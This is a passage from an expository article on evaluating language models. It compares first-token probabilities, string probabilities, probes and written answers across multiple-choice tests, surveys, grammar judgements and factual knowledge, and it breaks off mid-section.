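| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the first-token score makes Gemma look as if it knows very little. Gemma usually started by repeating "Answer:", which put its letter in third place. Reading the probabilities at the third token helped a little, but its text answers were still more consistent. (The first paper gives Llama 2 7B's accuracy by text as 41.0%, so details of the scoring seem to have changed slightly.)

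The mismatch rate is much larger than the difference in accuracy. For Llama 2 7B, the methods disagreed on 51% of questions, but the text was only 8 percentage points more accurate. In some of the disagreements the first token was right and the text was wrong, and in many both must have been wrong. Two methods with the same accuracy can therefore disagree about many individual facts.

These models are from 2023 and early 2024, but the opening words of a response still make first-token probabilities hard to interpret in newer models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on school mathematics. The instruction-tuned version gave its top first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth choice about 0.0000003. It solved almost as many problems when the researchers forced it to start with the twentieth choice, so the first token's probability was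 almost useless for predicting whether the answer would be right.

### Bias towards particular letters

Even when a model starts its answer with a letter, it may favour a particular letter regardless of the option's content. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA 30B on 1,000 questions whose correct answers were split equally between the four letters. It chose A for 34.6% of them and D for 15.8%. Its accuracy on MMLU was 53.1% originally, 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A, and 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

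A model might be biased toward the letter A or toward the option that comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling or removing the letters and measuring how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points in the ordinary format and 5.1 when the letters were shuffled, so that A might label the third option. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out the option. Most of this model's bias therefore came from the letters, though for some other models the position mattered too.

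One correction is to ask each question several times, moving the options so that every answer appears once with every letter, and then average the probabilities. Suppose a model slightly prefers Canberra to Sydney as the capital of Australia, by 0.55 to 0.45, but also prefers A to B by 0.60 to 0.40. Multiplying the two preferences and rescaling gives these results:

| Order of the options | Canberra | Sydney |
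|---|---|---|
| A. Sydney, B. Canberra | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| A. Canberra, B. Sydney | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 |

In the first order, the model chooses Sydney only because of its letter. Averaging over the orders removes this effect, but with four options it takes four runs per question. Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe, which estimates the model's preference for each letter from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divides the probabilities on the remaining questions by that estimate. In the first row, this gives 0.45 ÷ 0.40, or about 1.12, for Canberra and 0.55 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.92, for Sydney, so the corrected answer is Canberra.

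*RBCorr* (2026) applies a similar idea to yes-or-no questions as well as to letters. It assumes that if each response is correct equally often, an unbiased model should give them all the same average logprob, and it corrects for any difference. This requires a balanced set of questions, because if "yes" is the right answer to most of them, a high average for "yes" may reflect knowledge rather than bias.

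These corrections help only if the letter probabilities reflect a choice between the options. In the follow-up by Wang and colleagues, Gemma 7B's and Llama 2 7B's written answers showed less letter bias than their first-token answers did after correction with PriDe. The researchers also measured how much each model's answer varied when they reordered the options. They used entropy, here in bits, which is 0 if the model always chooses the same answer and 1 if it divides its choices equally between two:

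| Model | First token | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The generated text was more stable than the first-token scores for the three models with high mismatch rates, but not for Mistral, which usually started with its answer. The first-token scores therefore make Gemma's and Llama 2's answers look less stable than they are.

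### Starting the reply for the model

Researchers can often avoid an opening by writing the start of the reply themselves. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, began each reply with a sentence that ended "my answer is:" and then read the letters' probabilities. This also helps with replies like "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is a valid letter but has nothing to do with the choice. They compared the results with ordinary first-token scores and with an instruction in the prompt:

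| Model, accuracy on MMLU | First token | With an instruction | After the added opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% |

Gemma 2 gained 38 points without learning anything, so its low first score was almost entirely due to the test. The method can also lower scores, as it did on a test of moral decisions, where Gemma 7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. Cappelletti and colleagues report that scores with the added opening often matched those from full written replies, which take much longer to produce.

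Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found that newer models can fail in the same way when one question contains another. They showed models a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question that ended with a request for a letter. The models had to predict how many of 100 people who had read only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models almost always started by answering the quoted question instead of giving a number. For Qwen3-8B, the five numbers typically had a combined probability of less than one in a trillion.

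After the program divided by the total for the five numbers, its forecasts still looked reasonable. Guo and colleagues had each model answer the questions from the note alone, then measured how well the forecasts separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average for the three models was 0.49. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the numbers received nearly all the probability and the score rose to 0.62. That score is still poor, and the forecasts were slightly less accurate as probabilities than a constant forecast of 50%.

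Written forecasts did worse than the probabilities after the added opening, by 0.08 on average across four models. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages, although the probabilities behind that answer varied from passage to passage. Reading the text is therefore not always the better method, because the probabilities can show differences in confidence that are lost when the model writes one number.

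Very small probabilities can also contain useful information. In another test, a program asked the Qwen3 models whether their own answers to general-knowledge questions were true. The words "True" and "False" had almost no probability, because the models were about to write the labels "(A" or "(B". The probability of "True" alone identified right answers slightly worse than chance (0.47), but comparing it with the probability of "False" at the same position raised the score to 0.86. The same kind of comparison had failed for the forecasts, so only testing such a score against known answers can show whether it works.

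Guo and colleagues recommend checking how much probability the model assigns to the options, which token is most probable, and what text the model then generates. These checks take little compute and would have revealed the problem with Gemma 2.

### Opinions

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*) found that the two methods gave almost the same results on survey questions, in contrast to the high mismatch rates for Llama 2. They had models answer as people of a stated gender and ethnicity. To check their use of probabilities, they asked OLMo-2-7B each question 100 times and compared the shares of the sampled answers with the probabilities. The average distance was 0.034, where 0 means the two are identical.

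For a question with two options, this distance is the difference between an option's probability and its share of the answers. If the true probability is 0.50, chance alone will make the share in 100 samples differ from it by about 0.04 on average. Sampling error could therefore explain most or all of the distance Lutz and colleagues found.

Several features of the experiment made agreement likely. The prompt required the model to reply with only one of the listed options in a fixed format, which left no room for introductory text or reasoning. The researchers also adjusted the probabilities for the temperature and compared them with many sampled answers instead of a single reply. The check covered only one model, so it doesn't show that the probabilities and sampled answers would agree as closely for the other four.

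*MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, points out that the two methods must agree when decoding is greedy and the answer is a single token at the start of the reply. They can disagree when the answer has several tokens, even with greedy decoding. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models to rate general statements and compared each written rating with the most probable one. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95% to 99% of items, but OLMo did so for as few as 58%, although nearly all the probability was on valid ratings.

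The paper explains that models write a number token by token. Suppose a model splits numbers into digits and gives "80" a probability of 0.40, "70" 0.30 and "75" 0.30. Greedy decoding first picks "7", which has a probability of 0.60, so it never writes "80", the most probable rating. Slight differences between the prompts for the two methods also contributed to the mismatch, so it is an upper limit on how far the models' writing departed from their probabilities.

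Other survey studies find larger differences. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten models predict the answers of real people in four political surveys, given facts about each person. They compared eight ways of getting an answer and varied whether the options had letters and whether they appeared in reverse order. This is how consistently the larger models answered across those versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

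| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| Probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First token, limited to the options | 0.53 |
| Written answer, limited to the options | 0.74 |
| Free text, then sorted by the same model | 0.76 |

The written answers also usually matched people's real answers better, especially for vote choice. For the 2016 US election, however, first-token probabilities predicted the votes of groups, such as women or people from one state, about as well as the other methods or better. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities for simulated surveys. Their results measure how well a model predicts other people, which it could do badly while having stable preferences of its own. Some of the low scores came from replies that had no valid option among the likely first tokens.

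Results from written answers also depend on how the text is generated. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four models' answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in several countries. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and its replies were sampled, their average squared difference from the American answers was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. With greedy decoding, the difference was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the two most distant countries in the comparison. When the model gave short answers without reasoning, the difference was 0.041 with sampling and 0.094 with greedy decoding.

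A probability read at the start of a reply can at best predict the short answers sampled from the model, so it may not match answers given after reasoning even when both measurements are correct.

The choice of measure can also change the size of the difference found in an experiment on belief. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compared two methods of changing what a model treats as real. The two answer options had little probability, so the researchers also sampled replies and had another model sort them. For fictional things, one method trailed the other in Llama 3.3 70B by 33.8 percentage points when measured by token probabilities, but by 15.8 when measured by sampled text.

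Neither method necessarily predicts what a model will do. *AgentHabit* (2026) studied four models' habits, such as decorating text with symbols, on everyday tasks. The description with the highest average logprob matched a model's most common behaviour in 28.3% of cases, and the model's multiple-choice answers matched it in 45.7%. The two methods agreed with each other in 33.7% of cases.

### Using token probability to filter written answers

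Researchers can also combine the methods by having the model write an answer and keeping it only if its token probability is high enough. Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, used this approach to look for facts missing from Wikidata. They gave GPT-3 eight examples and a subject, and recorded the answer and the probability of its first token. On facts already in Wikidata, its unfiltered answers were correct 53% of the time on average, which is too low for a database.

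They then sorted the answers to each kind of question by probability and looked for a cutoff above which enough of them were right. Suppose 53 of 100 answers are correct, including 36 of the 40 most probable ones. Keeping only those 40 raises the share of correct answers to 90%, but loses 17 correct ones. Requiring higher accuracy can mean discarding many more answers. For questions about people's native languages, they could keep about 70% of GPT-3's answers at 90% accuracy, but only 22% at 95%.

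Veseli and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata with 90% accuracy, for about $168,000. People checked 800 of the new facts and counted those they judged "correct" or "likely" as right. The 90% is an average weighted by the number of facts of each kind, and two-thirds of the facts were about the language a work is written in. The simple average across the 16 kinds of fact is 74%. Accuracy was 24% for owners and 14% for capitals.

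The filter worked best where the answer is easy to guess from the subject's name. A model may often infer a person's native language from the name alone, so it can assign high probability to an answer that is usually right without having stored any facts about the person. A correct, high-probability answer is therefore weaker evidence of a stored fact for native languages than for, say, the place where a company was founded.

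A filter based on the first token also cannot distinguish answers that start with the same token. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Adam Lambert" when the answer is "Adam Smith". The filter would accept the wrong name if "Adam" had a high probability.

The same study looked at cases where a model started a wrong answer even though the right one had a probability of at least 0.2. The wrong first token had an average probability of about 0.3 in base models of all sizes, but this average rose steadily with size in instruction-tuned models. A probability cutoff that removes most of a small or base model's errors may therefore let through many more from a large instruction-tuned model, so researchers need to set the cutoff separately for each model.

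## Comparisons on grammar and sentence comprehension

Grammar allows a cleaner comparison than facts or opinions, because researchers can read both a model's preference and its stated verdict from token probabilities. They don't need a program to extract an answer from a written reply, so extraction errors cannot explain a difference between the results.

### Preferring a sentence and judging it

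Linguists have long studied grammar by asking native speakers whether a sentence sounds right. To test language models, they often use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The two sentences share most of their words, so the effects of length and word frequency largely cancel out.

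A researcher can also ask the model whether each sentence is good English. The answer is a metalinguistic judgement, meaning a judgement about language, and it may not match the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences. In an invented example, the grammatical sentence has a logprob of −22 and the ungrammatical one −27, so the model is about 148 times more likely to write the first. When asked for a judgement, it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 for the first sentence and 0.60 for the second, with the rest on "No". "Yes" is the more likely answer for both, so the model would accept the ungrammatical sentence too.

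### From sentence probability to an explicit question

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, measured this mismatch on four tasks:

| Task | Test items | Question to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple sentences and 222 news items | Which word comes next? |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as an archer releasing an "arrow" or an "interview" | Which of these two words is more likely? |
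| Sentence judgement | 735 minimal pairs | Is this sentence good English? |
| Sentence comparison | the same 735 pairs | Which of these two sentences is better? |

For each task, they compared a direct measurement with three kinds of prompt. With "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", they looked up the probability of "wings" in four ways:

1. In the direct method, the model sees only the unfinished sentence.
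2. The simple question asks which word is likely to come next and then gives the sentence, so "wings" still directly follows "large".
3. The instruction has the same order but begins by telling the model that it is a helpful writing assistant.
4. The complex question gives the sentence first, then asks for the best next word and ends with "Answer:", which separates "wings" from "large".

A model that did the task perfectly would give "wings" the same probability every time.

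The six models were three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not return token probabilities for its chat models.

The direct method nearly always did best. Among the exceptions, the smallest Flan-T5 predicted words better with the instruction, and the two GPT-3.5 models did relatively well on word comparison when given the complex question. Every model that scored above chance on grammar judged it better when it saw both sentences of a pair than when it saw one at a time. Direct and prompted results generally correlated less as the task or the prompt became less like predicting the next word.

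A small test in Mandarin Chinese gave the opposite result. When GPT-3.5 had to choose the better of two sentences, prompting was about 80% accurate and the direct method 60%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may need some Chinese text before it can score a Chinese sentence well.

### What a wrong verdict proves

Hu and Levy conclude that a failed metalinguistic judgement does not prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge, because the model has to both apply the rule and report the result in reply to a question. They compare this with linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They propose that a model's string probabilities correspond to its competence and its answers to prompts correspond to its performance.

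Roni Katzir, a critic of language models as theories of human language, rejects the distinction between knowledge and performance for models. He argues that people can often correct a grammatical slip if they have more time, but that more time doesn't help a model, so its errors show gaps in its knowledge. Hu and Levy reply that worked examples or written reasoning can correct a model's errors. Models that reason before answering have strengthened this reply since 2023, because they do use extra time.

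The conclusion is only a reason to doubt negative results. A higher probability for the grammatical sentence is still weak evidence that the model has learned a general rule if it could have picked up the word combination from its training text. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) addressed this by rebuilding all 67 types of minimal pair in BLiMP, a standard grammar test, with common, rare and very rare words. Across seven base models, the accuracy of string probability was on average only 1.5 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones.

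### Stated judgements in newer models

When larger models are asked about grammar, their answers are now at least as accurate as judgments based on their string probabilities, and for many of these models the answers are more accurate. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using eight wordings of the question. String probabilities gave better results for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, while asking gave better results for larger ones.

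The experiments of White and Arase on ten models show a similar pattern. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over common, rare and very rare words:

| Model | String probability | "Yes" or "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 82.7% |
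| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 87.2% |

Asking was more accurate than string probability for eight of the ten models. For the tuned Gemma 4 31B, string probability would badly underestimate how well the model can tell sentences apart. White and Arase suggest that the probability a tuned model gives a sentence on its own may reflect a preference for conversational format. They write that tuning consistently lowers the accuracy of string probability, but in their figures it rose by 1.1 points for Llama.

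Some of the apparent progress since 2023 may come from a change in scoring. Hu and Levy scored the verdict on each sentence separately, while White and Arase counted a pair as correct if "Yes" was more probable after the grammatical sentence than after the ungrammatical one. In the invented example with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, the first rule gives half marks and the second gives full marks. But scoring cannot explain the whole change, because the small Gemma model scored close to chance under the easier rule.

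The two methods also succeed on different parts of grammar, so neither alone shows all the rules a model has learned. With common words, six base models averaged 93% on causative sentences with the yes-or-no question and 73% with string probability. These sentences depend on whether a verb can describe making something happen. On one type of sentence with a gap where the subject would be, the scores were 76% with the question and 96% with string probability.

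Song and colleagues also found little overlap between the two methods, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If each method got 100 of 1,000 pairs wrong, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that both methods got only about 33 of the same pairs wrong.

They then tested whether a model's judgments are based on its own probabilities. If so, the judgments should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start. They did not, and the correlation between judgments and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model. A large model that judges grammar well is therefore probably not using the probabilities it writes with. It may have learned some of its answers from text about grammar, which would be a different kind of knowledge.

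Models' stated judgements are still poor for some types of sentence. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) began by looking for types that GPT-4o judged badly. Explaining the rule to models before asking for a judgement helped in some of the cases printed in the paper, but in others the models failed to make full use of the explanation.

### The dispute over comprehension questions

In 2024 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues reported that models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered short comprehension questions less accurately than people, who scored about 90%. The models also sometimes changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question. A constructed example in the same style is "Anna hugged Ben and Ben was hugged by Carla. In this context, was Carla hugged?" The correct answer is "No", because nobody in the text hugs Carla.

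*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test was harder than it looked. About 40% of the questions were about actions that people usually return, such as hugging and kissing, and the words "in this context" can lead a reader to assume that Carla got a hug back. People and the two weakest models made more errors on these questions.

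Rakshit and colleagues gave the same questions to 120 new participants. Those who could see the text and question together scored 85.2%. Those who saw the question only after the text had disappeared scored 73.0%, below GPT-4 and Falcon 180B. The researchers note that the original 90% included two very easy check questions, about 5% of the trials, which they left out of their own figures. Leaving these out explains little of the difference, because removing 5% of trials that everyone got right would lower 90% only to about 89.5%.

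They also compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after each question in Llama 2 70B. The target answer was more probable on every item, although the model was less certain about hugging and similar actions. This is strong evidence that the model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The result doesn't explain the wrong answers in the original study, which may have come from a different prompt, the sampling or the way the replies began. The original researchers also repeated questions within a conversation, which may lead a model to change its answer.

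Some of the errors came from the marking. New participants judged 840 longer replies, and Rakshit and colleagues changed a mark only if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 replies from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, which raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. One reply said that the text did not reveal whether Molly hugged John, and the original coders marked it wrong because the target was "No". But for about 38% of the replies, the new judges did not reach 80% agreement either way, so any accuracy figure based on these replies is rough.

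The two sides disagree about what makes a test fair. Dentella and others on one side argue that models should face the same questions as people. They object to comparing the probabilities of two sentences because linguists have people judge a sentence without seeing its partner. They also have a point about practical use, since users see a model's answers and not its probabilities.

Researchers on the other side, including Hu, argue that the same question can test different things in people and models. People can already follow instructions and answer questions, so their errors are likely to reveal something about their language, while a model may err because it fails at those other skills. Rakshit and colleagues add that people normally hear or read a sentence once, so the participants who could not reread gave the better measure of ordinary comprehension.

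That last argument is less convincing, because a model can refer back to the whole text while it answers. If the aim is to measure what a reader can work out from the text, the participants who could reread are the fairer comparison, and they did better than all the models in the original study. Newer models have since overtaken those participants, and in December 2025 OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 answered every question correctly.

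The dispute also covers grammar, where Dentella and colleagues had criticised earlier models for misjudging a handful of difficult sentences. When Rakshit and colleagues asked people to rate seven sentences of the same types, the average ratings contradicted the supposedly correct textbook verdict on six. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 when it was simply asked for them, and at 0.89 when it was told to answer as a linguist who studies language in use. When told to answer as an expert in formal syntax, it matched the textbook verdict on five of the seven. With only seven sentences, a correlation of 0.60 could easily arise by chance, but a stated judgement clearly can change with the standard the prompt suggests.

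### Predicting how people read

Reading times offer a way to compare the two methods without deciding which sentences are correct. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict. Researchers measure this with surprisal:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 has about 6.6.

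Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, asked six instruction-tuned models to list the words of a sentence in order of reading difficulty, after showing them three examples. In a separate prompt, they asked for the words in order of probability. They compared both lists with people's reading times, and did the same with the models' surprisal:

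| Rank correlation with reading time | Eye-tracking data | Self-paced reading |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.19 |
| Order of difficulty, when asked | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.05 |
| Order of probability, when asked | −0.01 to 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.13 |

The prompted lists were almost useless. They also correlated only weakly with the models' own surprisal, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. Sorting a whole sentence is awkward, but the results were no better when Kuribayashi and colleagues used only the first five words on each list. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

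Surprisal also doesn't measure how much a model knows. Base models that predicted text better tended to predict reading times worse, and some of the best reading-time predictions came from the smallest versions of GPT-2 and OPT. Instruction-tuned models usually did worse than base models that were equally good at predicting text.

### Grammatical information inside the model

A model may give an ungrammatical sentence, such as "The key to the cabinets are on the table", a higher probability than a long, correct sentence about something unusual. Minimal pairs don't reveal this weakness of string probability, because the two sentences in each pair are nearly identical. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, therefore looked for grammatical information in models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes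 text.

They took 50,000 sentences from news and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the activations at the end of each sentence. The six base models had 1 to 9 billion parameters. For the tests, the researchers used sentences that linguists had written or labelled, and compared the probe with the average logprob per token. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

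| Test | Average logprob | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing within a pair | 75% | 88% |
| BLiMP, unpaired sentences | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| CoLA, unpaired sentences | about 0.64 | about 0.80 |
| SyntaxGym, unpaired sentences | about 0.52 | about 0.69 |

The unpaired scores give the probability that a random acceptable sentence ranks above a random unacceptable one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Logprob accuracy was 75% on paired BLiMP sentences, but the score fell to near guessing when the same sentences were no longer compared in their pairs. The probe's performance dropped less.

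Two results suggest that the probe doesn't simply measure how probable a sentence is. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the logprobs (0.09 to 0.47). It also did worse than logprobs at telling "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible.

The probe also worked in languages it had not been trained on. For Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for logprobs. But logprobs were more accurate than the probe for all six models on English sentences that leave out words the reader can supply, and for all four models tested on Dutch minimal pairs.

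Wang and colleagues also asked the models to state their judgements, with worked examples in the prompt, and the probe was more accurate than these judgements for every model on every English test. But they used only base models of modest size, and White and Arase found the most accurate stated judgements in large instruction-tuned models. Whether a probe would also be more accurate than stated judgements in those models remains an open question.

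## What the two methods show about belief

Researchers can also use probes to test whether a model stores facts that it fails to give in its answers. If it does, scoring and sampling both underestimate its knowledge, even when done carefully.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with a definition of knowledge that applies to both a model's outputs and its activations. The definition depends on how answers compare with each other, as does the modest sense of belief, which is a stable preference for one answer over its rivals.

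### Knowledge as correct ranking

The researcher lists plausible answers to a question, including different wordings of the correct one, and gives each a score. They then pair every correct wording with every wrong answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that scoring method, is

K = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score ÷ all pairs

A K of 1 means full knowledge, and random scores would give about 0.5. The full definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question. To save computation, Gekhman and colleagues used only one phrasing, so their results don't show how stable the rankings are across phrasings.

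The study compared four scores. The first two were the string probability and its length-normalised version. The third, P(True), is the probability that the model answers "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. In the study's prompt, A stood for "correct" and B for "incorrect", so the score was the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. The fourth score came from a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a proposed answer is correct.

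One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | String probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
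| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By string probability, the correct answer scores higher in three pairs, since "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" scores above none. Length normalisation makes the result worse because it raises "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, just above "Volvo". (The figures fit a square root for "Volvo" and a cube root for "BMW Group", which has an extra token.) With P(True), the correct answer scores higher in five pairs, since "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two. This count excludes a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group".

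The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but all its scores are below 0.5, so a researcher who used 0.5 as the cutoff for accepting single answers would reject both correct ones.

K can also differ from a model's ability to answer. Suppose a question has two correct wordings and three wrong answers. A model that ranks one correct wording first and the other last has a K of 3/6. A model that ranks a wrong answer first and the two correct wordings next has a K of 4/6, although its top answer is wrong. Surface-form competition also gives a rare wording such as "Volvo Buses" a low string probability, even if the model knows the answer. This affects P(True) less, because the prompt already contains the wording.

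### How much the outputs miss

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and leave little room for dispute. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question. The researchers prompted for the name alone, which made the answers easy to extract, and used another language model to judge which were correct. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the list.

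The probe had a higher average K than any output-based score for every model and every kind of fact. P(True) was always the best output-based score, and the average relative gap between it and the probe was 40%. If P(True) ranked 50% of pairs correctly, for example, a 40% gap would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, it was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B.

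In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although none of the 1,000 samples contained it. The figure fell to 7.2% when the correct answer also had to have a string probability below 0.01. Luck could explain some cases where the list of candidate answers was as short as the one for the Volvo. But the marriage questions averaged over 200 candidates each, based on the judge's totals, and chance would rarely put the right answer first in a list that long.

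The researchers also let each method choose one answer per question. These are the average accuracies for the three models:

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common of the 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Highest string probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

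Counting and scoring gave almost the same accuracy, as expected for short answers that need little extraction. The probe was much better at ranking pairs, but only slightly more accurate when it had to choose from the samples. Its accuracy rose much more when the researchers supplied the correct answer, but a model that can pick the correct answer from a list may still be unable to produce it unaided.

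### Could the probe be supplying the knowledge?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn facts that the model does not have. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the people and things in the training questions out of the test questions. They also trained classifiers on the same examples using only the words of each question and answer, or only the model's initial representation of those words. These classifiers got over 95% of the training examples right. On the test examples, where guessing would get 50%, they got 49% to 51% right and the probe got 64%.

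This is good evidence that the probe used something the model had computed. The probe might still have learned to favour answers to which the model assigns a high probability, because its correct training examples were greedy answers and its wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. But that preference cannot explain the 9%, because it would lower the probe's score for a correct answer the model never wrote.

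In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested a related objection, that a probe predicting from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly may simply detect hard questions. A probe trained on a different model's activations usually predicted this about as well, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On the questions where they differed, a probe trained on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so question difficulty cannot explain their result. Training a probe on a second model's activations would still help show how much of the ranking is specific to the first model.

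*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that a model can produce a false answer by association in nearly the same way as it recalls a true one. The model's activations therefore mainly show whether it is drawing on stored information, rather than whether the answer is true.

The objection is stronger when a language model reads the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied methods in which a second model describes the first one's activations in words. On simple facts such as countries' currencies, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% both with the better of two such methods and when it saw the original text without the activations. The second model often gave its own answers when it knew facts that the first did not.

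### A verdict lost at the last step

Several studies compare probes with written verdicts. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* that probes consistently did better on six datasets about text quality and common sense. A written verdict can be wrong even when the probabilities behind it contain the right information.

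Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 after valid arguments and 0.95 after invalid ones. Its written answer will be "yes" every time, which doesn't distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones, but a probability cutoff of 0.97 would separate them perfectly.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case like this. They asked Qwen3 models whether 1,200 conclusions followed from stated premises, and half of the conclusions did. The smallest model said "yes" to all of them. The researchers then measured how well the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

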